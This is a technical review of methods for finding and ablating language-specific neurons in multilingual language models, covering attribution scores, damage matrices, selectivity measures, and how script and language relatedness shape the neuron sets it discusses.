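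Integrated gradients largely solve this by averaging the gradient at several points between zero and the actual activation. At activations of 1, 3 and 5, the gradients are 0.197, 0.045 and 0.007. Their average times 6 is 0.497, almost exactly the true drop. Dai and colleagues used this method on BERT. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so Onami and colleagues chose the single-gradient version to reduce computation. Another remedy is to take the gradient of the log-odds instead of the probability. That would make the estimate exact in this example, but not in a real network, where later layers are also nonlinear.

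Onami and colleagues average each neuron's scores over a task's training examples, so a neuron that helps on some examples and hurts on others can have an average near zero. They take the top 0.5 percent of neurons and test them on separate examples. The units they score include more than feed-forward neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B the top 0.5 percent is 5,570 units, which matches a count of the outputs of five matrices in each layer, three in attention and two in the feed-forward block. Counting only the entries of the feed-forward block's inner list would give about 2,300.

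Of these 5,570 units, 2,055 were in the top set for all seven tasks that Onami and colleagues studied.

### Attribution patching on minimal pairs

Carefully matched prompts can remove much of what tasks share. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses minimal pairs, two prompts that differ in one detail and need different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is".

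The direct test is activation patching. One runs the model on the first prompt, replaces a neuron's activation with its value from the second, and records how much the preference for "are" over "is" changes. This needs a separate run for every neuron. Attribution patching estimates the result for all neurons from two forward passes and one backward pass:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

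Han and colleagues take the gradient of the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers, before the model turns these into probabilities. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.5 on "keys" and 2.0 on "key", and a gradient of 0.4. Its score is (2.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = 0.2. A neuron that fires equally for all English text therefore scores zero. Multiplying the full activation on "keys" by the gradient would instead give 1.0, of which 0.8 comes from activation common to both prompts.

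Han and colleagues kept a pair only if its two versions had the same number of tokens and the model answered both correctly. They measured activations at the last token before the answer, added up each neuron's scores over all pairs and took the top 0.1 percent of neurons with positive scores.

These requirements make the method hard to apply to whole languages, because a sentence and its translation differ in almost every token and rarely have the same length. The language tasks in Han and colleagues' study concern English grammar and word meaning, so their "language neurons" are not neurons specific to one language. Comparing prompts that differ only in the requested output language might find neurons that help to choose the language, but it would cancel out any that the model needs for writing in both.

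Attribution patching is still a linear estimate and can be badly wrong. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared it with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about who receives an object. For the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the estimated and actual effects were almost uncorrelated (0.006). Their method, RelP, replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP and reached a correlation of 0.956 with about the same amount of computation. These figures are for the summed outputs of whole blocks, so the accuracy for single neurons may differ.

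Methods that agree well on blocks can still produce different lists of neurons. Li and Subramani applied RelP and a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients to the same tasks. On average, only 16 percent of the neurons selected for a task with either method were selected with both. The selected neurons were still relevant, since ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on it far more than ablating another task's neurons did. But given the low overlap, no single list should be treated as the complete set of neurons behind an ability.

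### Models with many experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small router picks a few experts, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a routing weight. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer, each with 768 neurons, and uses eight of them per token.

Here a high activation can count for little if the expert has a small routing weight. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, therefore include the weight in their score:

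score = √(sum over tokens of (p × a)²) × length of the neuron's row of W₂

Here a is the neuron's gated product and p is its expert's routing weight, which is zero when the router does not select the expert. Apart from p, this is Zhao and colleagues' feed-forward score combined over all tokens, and it also needs only forward passes. Zhou and colleagues used 128 documents for each type of content, half to choose the neurons and half to check whether the choice was stable.

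All the neurons in an expert share the same routing weight. If medical text often goes to one expert, all of its neurons get higher medical scores, regardless of what each one does. To estimate how much of the difference between domains this could explain, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much two domains' sets would overlap if routing were the only cause. The neurons inside an expert would then rank in the same order for every domain, and the overlap would depend only on how many neurons each expert supplied to each set. The actual overlap was 20 to 75 percent of the calculated figure, depending on the model and the size of the sets. Domains therefore differ both in which experts they use and in which neurons they use within an expert.

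Like Zhao and colleagues' score, this one measures how much a neuron contributes to the layer's output, but not whether that contribution improves the prediction.

### Choosing a method

The right score depends first on whether the question is about a whole language or domain, or one narrow distinction. For a narrow distinction, such as singular versus plural verbs, minimal pairs work best because they remove many irrelevant differences. For large models, RelP is probably safer than plain gradients, at least until someone has checked the gradients against real patching on a sample of neurons.

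When looking for a whole language's neurons with limited compute, the size of a neuron's contribution is a reasonable first score, since it takes about as much compute as LAPE. In a mixture-of-experts model, it should include the routing weight. The scores must still be compared between languages, and the method determines whether the length of the neuron's row in W₂ affects the result. Dividing a neuron's French score by its total over all languages cancels the row length, because the row is the same in every language. This leaves essentially Armstrong and colleagues' share score, which uses activations alone. Subtracting the neuron's average score in the other languages from its French score keeps the row length as a factor.

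Activation times gradient is better suited to finding the neurons a model needs to predict French. One can compute each neuron's score using the gradient of the loss on ordinary French text, then compare it with the neuron's scores on other languages. A forward and a backward pass take roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass alone, which is practical for a few hundred texts per language. Integrated gradients multiply that computation by the number of interpolation points, so they make most sense for a smaller group of promising neurons.

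With more computing time, one can check a shortlist directly by zeroing its neurons one at a time. For 1,000 neurons and 100 texts, this takes 100,000 runs, compared with 35 million for all the neurons in Llama-2 7B. Because neurons can compensate for the loss of others, the shortlist also needs a test with all its neurons zeroed at once.

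## Switching off a language's neurons and measuring the damage

A scoring method picks a set of candidate neurons for each language. To test whether a language depends on its set, researchers switch off the whole set and measure the effect on that language and all the others. In some studies, this destroys the model's ability in that language and barely affects the rest. In another, switching off the neurons that LAPE had picked for a language harmed it less than switching off random ones.

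### The procedure

1. Choose between zero-ablation and mean-ablation. The reference text for mean-ablation is usually in the other languages, so that a French neuron does on French what it does elsewhere. The two can give very different answers for the same neurons, so it is worth running both.
2. Draw random controls. Each needs as many neurons as the candidate set, from the same layers. One draw may happen to include an unusually important neuron, so a study should use several.
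3. Test every language with the model intact and again with each set switched off, on text that played no part in choosing the neurons. Neurons that stand out on one sample usually stand out less on the next. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, single neurons that seemed highly selective for a concept such as Paris lost more than half of that selectivity on new material.
4. Enter the changes in a damage matrix, with a row for each set switched off and a column for each language tested. The diagonal holds the on-target damage and all other cells hold the off-target damage.
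5. Calculate a measure of selectivity, with some estimate of the noise.

### Three measures of selectivity

The simplest measure is a ratio:

selectivity = average on-target damage / average off-target damage

The ratio of on-target to off-target damage becomes unstable when the off-target damage is close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues subtract the effect of switching off a random set of neurons from every cell, and their off-target averages in three models are −0.012, −0.060 and 0.006 nats. A negative value means that switching off the chosen neurons damaged the other domains less than switching off random ones. The 0.006 comes from Mistral-7B, where the on-target average is 3.37 nats, and it produces their highest ratio, 595 to 1. If the off-target average had been 0.016, the ratio would have been about 210 to 1. The difference between on-target and off-target damage would have fallen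 only from 3.36 to 3.35 nats, so it is a safer main figure to report.

Damage per neuron is the on-target damage divided by the number of neurons in the set. It favours small sets, because a good ranking puts the most important neurons first, although it is meant to make sets of different sizes comparable. In Mistral-7B, switching off the top 2,293 Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats, or 2.7 thousandths of a nat per neuron. Switching off the top 9,175 raised it by 8.58 nats, or 0.9 thousandths per neuron. The two figures differ by a factor of almost three, even though the model and scoring method are the same. Comparing methods at equal set sizes avoids this bias.

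LangSpec-F1, which Le and Li introduced together with CRANE, works on test scores:

precision = on-target drop / (on-target drop + largest drop in any other language)

recall = on-target drop / original score in the target language

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score that rises counts as a drop of zero. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons in Llama-2 7B lowered the Vietnamese score from 0.372 to 0.223, a drop of 0.149. The largest drop in any other language was 0.106, in English. Precision is therefore 0.149 / (0.149 + 0.106) = 0.58, recall is 0.149 / 0.372 = 0.40, and LangSpec-F1 is 0.47.

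That number is hard to interpret because a model that guesses still gets 25 percent on a test with four options, and the intact model scored just 12.2 points above that in Vietnamese. If switching off a set of neurons reduced Vietnamese to guessing and harmed nothing else, the set would have a recall of 0.33 and a LangSpec-F1 of 0.49. If it also lowered another language's score by just as many points, the LangSpec-F1 would still be 0.40, even though the set was not selective at all.

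The off-target damage was severe, even though 0.47 looks nearly perfect on this scale. The English and Chinese exams also have four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Switching off the Vietnamese set removed about half of the model's above-chance accuracy on the English exam and two thirds on the Chinese one. The set seems to consist largely of neurons the model needs for all three languages.

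### The first damage matrices

In 2024, Tang and colleagues zeroed each language's LAPE neurons in Llama-2 7B and measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, all from after September 2022 so that the model could not have trained on it. Most of the large increases in perplexity were in the language whose neurons had been zeroed. BLOOM, Mistral and two other models showed the same pattern. In Llama-2 70B, Tang and colleagues also switched off only the French neurons, while raising the share of the model's neurons that LAPE selects for all languages together from 0 to 10 percent. Perplexity rose most in French, and Spanish was the only other language with a large increase.

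Llama-2 70B also answered open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The intact model's average scores ranged from 2.86 in Japanese to 4.30 in Chinese. The table shows how many points lower each language scored with language-specific neurons switched off than with random neurons switched off.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
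|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.72 | 0.66 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| French | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 1.65 | 1.34 | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| Vietnamese | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Indonesian | 0.51 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

Scores fell by an average of 1.38 points in the language whose neurons were switched off and 0.62 points in the other languages, a ratio of 2.2. Tang and colleagues are right that answers in the target language got much worse, but the damage spread far more than their perplexity matrices suggest. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French score more than the Spanish score. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the French, Spanish and Indonesian scores more than the Vietnamese score, though the differences for Spanish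 and Indonesian are small. Switching off random neurons moved scores by up to 0.26 points in either direction, so differences of that size mean little. The table has no English column, which would have shown how much of the damage was general.

### Damage per neuron and the missing English neurons

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the test on Llama-3.1-8B with mean-ablation, which sets each neuron to its average over the other six languages. The table compares the neurons LAPE finds with the paper's own single-language neurons, using the rise in loss on held-out Wikipedia text and the fall in accuracy on Belebele, a reading test with the same 900 four-option questions in every language.

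| Language | LAPE: neurons | Loss (nats) | Belebele (points) | Distribution-aware: neurons | Loss (nats) | Belebele (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 0.3 | 188 | 1.466 | 6.6 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.332 | 3.3 | 27 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| French | 822 | 0.141 | 0.7 | 780 | 1.208 | 5.0 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.075 | 1.4 | 616 | 1.843 | 7.1 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.918 | 4.6 | 199 | 1.662 | 6.8 |
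| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.336 | 2.7 | 915 | 0.605 | 2.4 |
| Japanese | 871 | 2.169 | 6.2 | 247 | 1.596 | 6.6 |

Averaged over the languages, switching off the distribution-aware neurons does 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as switching off LAPE's. The factor falls to 3.6 without English, where switching off LAPE's 61 neurons does almost no damage. The new method clearly fails only on Chinese, because it assigns most Chinese neurons to a set shared with Japanese.

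The factor of 4.9 also depends on the kind of ablation. With zero-ablation it drops to about 2.4, and LAPE's larger sets then do slightly more total damage, 0.41 nats on average compared with 0.37. English changes most, because zeroing the 188 English neurons hardly affects English. The 4.9 therefore reflects both the scoring method and an intervention that suits it. The control with equally large shifts in random neurons showed that the choice of neurons still matters.

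Set size does not explain the advantage. In Llama-3.1-8B, with equal numbers of neurons, including those shared by two or three languages, the distribution-aware selection's ratio of on-target to off-target damage was 4 to 8 times LAPE's. It was only 1.1 to 1.9 times that of Zhang and colleagues' method, which also rewards high activity.

Switching off the 989 neurons that both LAPE and the distribution-aware method picked raised loss on the target language by 0.265 nats and on other languages by 0.001. Switching off the 3,598 that only LAPE picked raised loss on the target language by 0.103 nats and on other languages by 0.021. Most of the neurons in a LAPE set therefore add little to the damage to the target language but cause nearly all of the damage to other languages.

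The pattern holds in other models. In Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically for many languages, average on-target damage was 1.57 nats for the distribution-aware neurons and 0.28 for LAPE's. In Llama-3.1-70B, switching off the distribution-aware English neurons raised the loss on English by 1.49 nats, compared with 0.23 for LAPE's.

### Two percent of the neurons

Armstrong and colleagues report the largest damage. They zeroed the 2 percent of neurons with the highest share score for each of four domains (English, Spanish, Chinese and code) in three instruction-tuned models. The average damage to the targeted domain exceeded the damage from zeroing random neurons by 1.82 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.19 in Llama-3.2-3B and 3.37 in Mistral-7B.

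The last of these averages, for Mistral-7B, is high mainly because of Chinese, at 8.58 nats. The other three domains average 1.6 nats, which still multiplies perplexity by about five. Armstrong and colleagues infer that larger models rely more heavily on such neurons. But the three models each come from a different company and differ in training data and design as well as size, so the trend could have other causes.

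An extra loss of 8.58 nats would typically lower a token's probability from 0.2 in the intact Mistral-7B to about 1 in 27,000, close to the 1 in 32,000 of uniform guessing. If the intact model's loss on Chinese was above about 1.8 nats, the damaged model does worse than uniform guessing, which is possible only if it puts most of its probability on wrong tokens. Armstrong and colleagues do not give the intact model's loss, but the 8.58 nats are in addition to any harm from switching off the random set, so the total increase is higher still.

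They also varied the share of neurons switched off from 0.5 to 20 percent. For Chinese in Mistral-7B, the damage was 6.09 nats at 0.5 percent, 8.58 at 2 percent and 9.03 at 5 percent, after which it hardly grew. Part of this flattening may come from the control. Switching off 20 percent of the neurons at random presumably does a lot of harm by itself, and these figures include only the damage beyond that.

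Armstrong and colleagues give two figures for the share of the maximum damage caused by switching off 2 percent of the neurons. They report about 94 percent across all domains and models in their list of contributions, but an average of 72 percent in their results section. Chinese in Mistral-7B reaches 92 percent, so the higher figure may describe the steepest curves rather than the average, which makes 72 percent safer to cite.

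The experiment is also small, with 96 passages of 512 tokens per domain and one random set per model. Armstrong and colleagues do not describe a separate set of texts for testing, so the damage may be somewhat overstated. Overstatement alone is very unlikely to explain damage of 8.58 nats, but some of the smaller effects could shrink on new text.

### Why LAPE's neurons hardly affected exam scores

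Le and Li got a very different result in Llama-2 7B, where zeroing LAPE's neurons did less damage than zeroing random ones. Zeroing the English set left the English exam score unchanged, while random neurons lowered it by 3.3 points. The Chinese exam score fell by 0.6 points with the Chinese set and by 3.1 with random neurons. The Vietnamese reading score rose by 1.1 points with the Vietnamese set and fell by 1.2 with random neurons. Le and Li conclude that LAPE finds neurons that prefer a language without being necessary for it. Their own method, CRANE, did better for English and Vietnamese but not for Chinese, where its LangSpec-F1 was 0.08, compared with 0.15 for random neurons. Zeroing CRANE's Chinese set hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese.

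Tang and colleagues found clear damage from switching off LAPE's neurons in the same model, so something else must differ between the studies. One candidate is the measure, because a multiple-choice test depends only on how the options compare. Suppose a model gives the right answer a log-probability of −1 and the best wrong one −2. If ablation lowers them to −4 and −5, the loss on the right answer rises by 3 nats, but the model still chooses correctly.

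Other results support this explanation. Switching off LAPE's Japanese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's perplexity on Japanese almost ninefold but lowered its Belebele score by only 6.2 points. Its score fell by 23.6 points on MGSM, a set of maths problems for which the model has to write out its reasoning in Japanese.

*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in models fine-tuned on English examples of each task. Zeroing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy only from 80.5 to 79.8 percent on XNLI, where the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another. On XQuAD, where the model answers a question with a passage from a text, zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the score for word overlap with the right answer from 77.5 to 63.2. In Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter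 model, the same score for Vietnamese fell from 74.6 to 45.0.

But the test format cannot be the whole explanation, because Le and Li also had an AI judge grade open-ended answers and found no large drops. In the chat version of Llama-2 7B, zeroing the sets of neurons LAPE identified changed the English score from 7.99 to 7.94 out of 10, the Vietnamese from 7.01 to 7.30 and the Chinese from 6.83 to 6.73. Tang and colleagues did see large drops with a similar test in the 70B model.

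Weak starting scores explain some of the difference. Llama-2's training data was only 0.13 percent Chinese and 0.08 percent Vietnamese, and the intact 7B model scored just 10 to 12 points above guessing on the tests in those two languages. In the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, switching off LAPE's Vietnamese neurons did lower the Belebele score, by 4.6 points. Across all seven languages, switching off the target language's set changed 392 answers from right to wrong and 219 from wrong to right. If the ablation had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about twice in a trillion tries. But in Le and Li's test, the rise of 1.1 points in Vietnamese amounts to 10 questions out of 900, which is well within the noise.

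Weak starting scores cannot explain why switching off random neurons did more harm than switching off LAPE's, but set size might. Tang and colleagues report that LAPE assigns 95 neurons to English in Llama-2 7B, 583 to Chinese and 836 to Vietnamese, so even the largest set is about a quarter of a percent of the model's neurons. Losing 95 neurons could easily leave an exam score almost unchanged, so it would be surprising if switching off 95 random ones lowered the score by 3.3 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting random sets of 27 to 915 neurons raised the loss by only 0.013 nats on average.

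Le and Li write that every method had the same neuron budget, but they do not give its size. They also count the columns of the feed-forward block's projection matrices as neurons. A column of W₂ produces one entry of the block's output, and every neuron in the block contributes to that entry, so silencing the column could do more harm than silencing a single neuron. If their random sets contained many W₂ columns and LAPE's did not, the comparison would be unfair to LAPE. This is a guess, but the published details do not rule it out.

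The choice between zero- and mean-ablation seems less important here. It cannot explain the difference between Le and Li's results and those of Tang and colleagues, because both studies used zeros. It may explain part of the difference from the Belebele results in Llama-3.1-8B, where using means instead of zeros increased the damage from ablating LAPE's Vietnamese neurons from 0.41 to 0.92 nats.

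Mondal and colleagues argue that setting a neuron to zero does not truly switch it off, because setting it to a low percentile of its own activations does more harm, but their results are mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting LAPE's Vietnamese neurons to their 10th percentile lowered the XQuAD score to 43.2, while zeroing them lowered it only to 69.2. For Hindi, zeroing did more harm, with a score of 49.9 compared with 62.8 at the 10th percentile.

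On balance, Le and Li's result shows that a rise in text loss is a poor guide to what the model can still do, but it does not show that LAPE's neurons are unnecessary. The sets were probably small, switching them off did only modest damage to ordinary text, and the model barely beat guessing on the exams, so its scores could hardly fall. A better test would switch off LAPE's, CRANE's and random neurons in a stronger model, with the same stated number of feed-forward neurons in each set, and measure both text loss and Belebele accuracy in every language.

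### Separating language from genre

A damage matrix compares languages fairly only if the test texts differ only in language. In Armstrong and colleagues' corpora, only the English text comes from Wikipedia, so genre varies along with language. Testing on more Wikipedia text cannot show whether their English neurons are partly neurons for encyclopaedic writing.

They also gave the models 150 maths word problems in English with each set switched off. Compared with switching off random neurons, switching off the English set changed accuracy by +1.3 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, −13.3 in Llama-3.2-3B and −2.0 in Mistral-7B. With so few problems, differences of about five points could be noise. Still, if the English sets held neurons the models need for English in general, all three models should have done clearly worse.

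This objection applies less to the Chinese result, because the Chinese and Spanish texts come from the same collection of translated sentences. If the style of that collection had determined which neurons were selected, the Spanish and Chinese sets should share many neurons. In Mistral-7B they share only about 50 out of 9,175.

Le and Li's study has a similar problem with tests. It measures English with MMLU, Chinese with C-Eval and Vietnamese with Belebele. If switching off a set of neurons lowers the English score, the damage may be to recall of the facts that MMLU tests rather than to English. Using Belebele for all three languages would have kept the questions the same.

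The distribution-aware study repeated its loss measurements on FLORES+, which contains the same sentences in every language and so removes most differences in topic and genre. The damage per neuron was 5.4 times that of LAPE, a slightly larger ratio than on Wikipedia. Switching off the English neurons also did more damage to English, 1.87 nats compared with 1.47 on Wikipedia. The test text is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. However, the neurons were still identified using Wikipedia, which covers different subjects in different languages.

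*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* uses parallel Chinese and English sentences to choose neurons and a separate set of parallel sentences to test them. Switching off the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, by between 1.0 nats (Qwen3-14B) and 9.8 nats (Llama-3.1-8B). So strong Chinese effects like the one in Mistral-7B also appear in a design without the genre problem.

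The choice of scoring method affects the results even with parallel text. The paper's finding that few models have selective English neurons came from scoring neurons by activation times gradient. When neurons were scored by the size of their activations in a subset of nine models, seven showed clear selectivity for Chinese and seven for English.

Parallel text also lets researchers compare damage per sentence. Languages need different numbers of tokens to say the same thing, so the same damage per token can add up to different totals. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 45 in Vietnamese, an extra 0.1 nats per token adds 2 nats to the English sentence and 4.5 to the Vietnamese one. Translations have a style of their own, however, so the test is worth repeating on text originally written in each language.

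### A checklist for judging a claim

- Look for the number of neurons in each set and for what the researchers counted as a neuron. Without both, nobody can compare the result with another study or judge whether the random control was fair.
- Ask for the whole damage matrix. It should include English and the target's closest relatives, because an average over distant languages can hide serious damage to one similar language.
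- Check that the random sets match the chosen set in number and layers, and that there were at least a few draws. If the random sets do more harm than the chosen one, find out why before drawing any conclusion about the chosen neurons.
- Make sure that the researchers chose the neurons on one sample of text and tested them on another.
- Compare the sources of the text. If each language has its own genre or its own exam, treat the result as provisional until someone repeats it on parallel text.
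- Convert perplexities to nats. For multiple-choice scores, subtract the guessing level first, and be sceptical of "no effect" if the intact model was only a few points above it.
- See whether the effect appears with both zero- and mean-ablation. If only mean-ablation does damage, the language may depend on the neurons staying at their usual level and not on anything they add.
- When a ratio is very high, look at its denominator. If the off-target damage is within the noise, use the difference instead.
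- Look for a task in which the model has to write in the language. A rise in text loss alone does not show how much of the ability is gone.

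## Related languages, scripts and the representations languages share

A damage matrix can show that switching off a set of neurons lowers performance on Chinese but not on French, but it can't show why. Chinese differs from French in both script and language family, so "Chinese neurons" might respond mainly to the script rather than the language. They might also help convert Chinese text into a form that later layers use for every language, or convert the result back. Comparing languages that share a script, a family or neither gives some evidence about what the neurons do, but the overlap between two languages' neurons depends heavily on how researchers choose them.

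### How much the sets overlap

Closely related languages share many of the neurons that LAPE identifies. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 290 neurons shared by Swedish and Danish, and 250 shared by Dutch and Afrikaans, which descends from Dutch. Those 250 make up 76.5 percent of the Dutch set and 59.0 percent of the Afrikaans set. The paper's appendix gives somewhat higher neuron counts for all four languages. With those counts, the 290 shared neurons would make up just over two thirds of the Swedish and Danish sets, rather than about three quarters.

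Kojima and colleagues ranked neurons by average precision and found almost no overlap between languages. In XGLM-564M, every pair of their six languages shares less than 5 percent of the 2,000 neurons chosen for each language. Oddly, French and Chinese are among the pairs with the most overlap, sharing 93 neurons, while Chinese and Japanese, which have many characters in common, share only 27. Two random sets of 2,000 would share about 18, but the overlap expected by chance is probably higher here because the chosen neurons are mainly in the first and last layers. If both sets came from the same quarter of the network, they would share about 72 by chance.

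A shared neuron in that table may respond differently to the two languages. Each language's set combines the neurons with the highest and the lowest average precision, so a neuron among the highest for Chinese and the lowest for French belongs to both sets.

The share score used by Armstrong and colleagues almost rules out overlap between languages, because a neuron's shares add up to one and it can't have a share above one half for two languages. In Mistral-7B, two random sets of 9,175 neurons would have about 184 in common. The Spanish and Chinese sets share about 50, and the English and Chinese sets share about two. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this separation to separate training text. But in most cases their sets for school subjects overlap just as little, even though switching those sets off does no clearly selective damage. Low overlap under this score is therefore weak evidence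 that two languages use different parts of the model.

A score that doesn't penalize sharing gives the opposite result. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) looked for neurons that move the residual stream from a language's own region towards one shared with English, and for neurons that move it back. They took the top 1,000 neurons of each type for Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian. The table compares some of the overlaps with those expected between random sets from the layers searched.

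| Score and model | Languages | Neurons per set | Shared | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, Llama-3.1-8B | Swedish, Danish | about 385 | 290 | under 1 |
| Average precision, XGLM-564M | French, Chinese | 2,000 | 93 | 18 |
| Average precision, XGLM-564M | Chinese, Japanese | 2,000 | 27 | 18 |
| Share score, Mistral-7B | Spanish, Chinese | 9,175 | about 50 | 184 |
| Movement towards the shared region, Llama-3-8B | Dutch, Italian | 1,000 | about 860 | 3 |
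| Movement towards the language's region, Llama-3-8B | Japanese, Korean | 1,000 | about 540 | 6 |

Letting a neuron belong to a group of languages and then switching off the group's neurons is more informative. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* does this for Llama-3.1-8B, where most Chinese neurons belong to a group shared with Japanese. Fixing that group's 232 neurons at their average activations on the other languages raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. French and Spanish share a group of only 129 neurons, compared with 780 for French alone and 616 for Spanish alone, so a model can evidently tell two languages apart even when they are closely related.

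Kojima and colleagues also found a link between Chinese and Japanese without counting shared neurons. They asked Llama-2 7B to translate English into Japanese while fixing another language's neurons at their typical values for that language. When they fixed the German, French or Spanish neurons, at most 3 percent of the answers were in that language, compared with 96 percent for Chinese. When they asked for German instead of Japanese, fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese only 2 percent of the time.

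### Script or language

Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons coincide. They think the shared characters are the likely reason, since the two languages are unrelated. Script doesn't explain all the groupings, however. The distribution-aware method also found 78 neurons that Chinese and Japanese share with Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters and belongs to a third family. Vocabulary that Vietnamese and Japanese borrowed from Chinese may play a part. Tezuka and Inoue studied neurons that move representations towards a language's region. Although Korean has its own alphabet, Japanese shares more of these neurons with Korean (about 540) than with Dutch (about 370).

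The number of language-specific neurons may not depend on script. Gurgurov and colleagues report more neurons for languages that don't use Latin letters and suggest that complex writing systems need dedicated neurons, but their own counts for Llama-3.1-8B cast doubt on this. The table gives the average number of neurons per language when LAPE selects the lowest 1 percent and the lowest 5 percent.

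| Languages | 1 percent | 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with non-Latin scripts | 706 | 2,629 |
| The same without Tibetan | 575 | 2,119 |
| Thirteen with Latin script, leaving out English | 390 | 2,793 |

At 5 percent the difference reverses. Maltese has 5,043 neurons and Afrikaans 3,803, both more than Hindi, while Korean has the second fewest, after English. Even at 1 percent, Maltese (617) and Turkish (476) have more than Arabic (400) and Russian (394). Perhaps a distinctive script gives a language more of the most selective neurons, which fire for nothing else, but not more neurons overall. Tibetan and Maltese may instead have large sets because the model presumably saw little text in either.

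The best way to separate script from language is to hold one fixed and change the other. Tang and colleagues give one example with two forms of the Chinese script. They switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese in Llama-2 70B and asked it in Simplified Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Mount Everest. The answer mixed English sentences with Chinese in Traditional characters, and at one point the Latin letters "my" and "ma" replaced two characters in the mountain's Chinese name. The model could evidently still produce Chinese, so at least some of the neurons must have been tied to the Simplified characters. However, this is a single answer, and many characters are the same in both forms.

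Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, did the reverse and kept the characters fixed. They collected 70 sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They gave Llama 3.2 1B each sentence on its own and then after a sentence that was clearly in one language. At each of the model's 16 layers, they averaged the vectors for the ambiguous sentence only. The added context moved this average towards the typical position of the context's language, so the model's representation of language depends on more than the characters in the sentence.

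Martins and Dunn also report that the model leans towards Spanish when there is no context, but this result is less certain. In layer 8, 77 percent of the ambiguous sentences are closest to the Portuguese average. In the last layer, two thirds are closest to the French average, as are 97 percent of those that follow a Portuguese sentence. The averages come from parliamentary debates, which may be a poor reference for short news sentences in the last layer.

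A unique script still makes a language easier to recognize. When Martins and Dunn trained a classifier on the same kind of vectors for about 200 languages, it almost perfectly identified Thai, the only language in the data with its alphabet, but confused Hindi with other languages written in Devanagari.

Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, so it would allow a cleaner test of whether neurons are specific to a language or to its script. One could select neurons using Cyrillic text, switch them off and measure how much performance drops on the same sentences in each alphabet. If performance dropped only on the Cyrillic version, the neurons would be specific to the script. If it dropped equally on both, they would be specific to Serbian or to something Serbian shares with related languages, which a test on Croatian and Russian could check.

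### Where the neurons sit

In the 2024 studies, language-specific neurons cluster at both ends of the network. Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 in Llama-2 70B, and about 7,000 of these are in the second layer. Layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four layers have more than 1,000 each. Kojima and colleagues found broadly the same distribution in XGLM, BLOOM and Llama-2.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, Gurgurov and colleagues found most language-specific neurons between layers 17 and 28 of 32, with only small peaks near the start. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found the Spanish and Chinese neurons in their three models mainly in the final layers, while the English and code neurons were spread more evenly. Because all three models are instruction-tuned, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moved early input processing into the part of the model that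 all languages share.

That explanation doesn't fit the Llama-3.1-8B result, because Gurgurov and colleagues used the base model, before any instruction tuning. They found the same late concentration in the base version of Mistral Nemo, and the distribution-aware study found it in the base Llama-3.1-8B using a different score. Instruction tuning may still add to the effect, but it can't be necessary. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with older base models is indirect.

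The scoring method may partly explain why studies find language-specific neurons in different layers. In BLOOM, LAPE finds them mainly in late layers, while average precision finds them in both early and late layers. However, the two studies used different sizes of the model, and Kojima and colleagues, who used average precision, also counted attention outputs as neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE's activity threshold favours the last layers.

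Tokenization is another possible explanation. Llama-2 has a small vocabulary and often splits non-English words into many pieces, so its early layers may have to put those words back together. Llama-3.1's vocabulary is four times as large. But the version of Mistral-7B that Armstrong and colleagues tested has a vocabulary about the same size as Llama-2's, and its language-specific neurons are also in late layers. Applying the same score to the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model could settle the question about instruction tuning.

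### Converting into and out of a shared form

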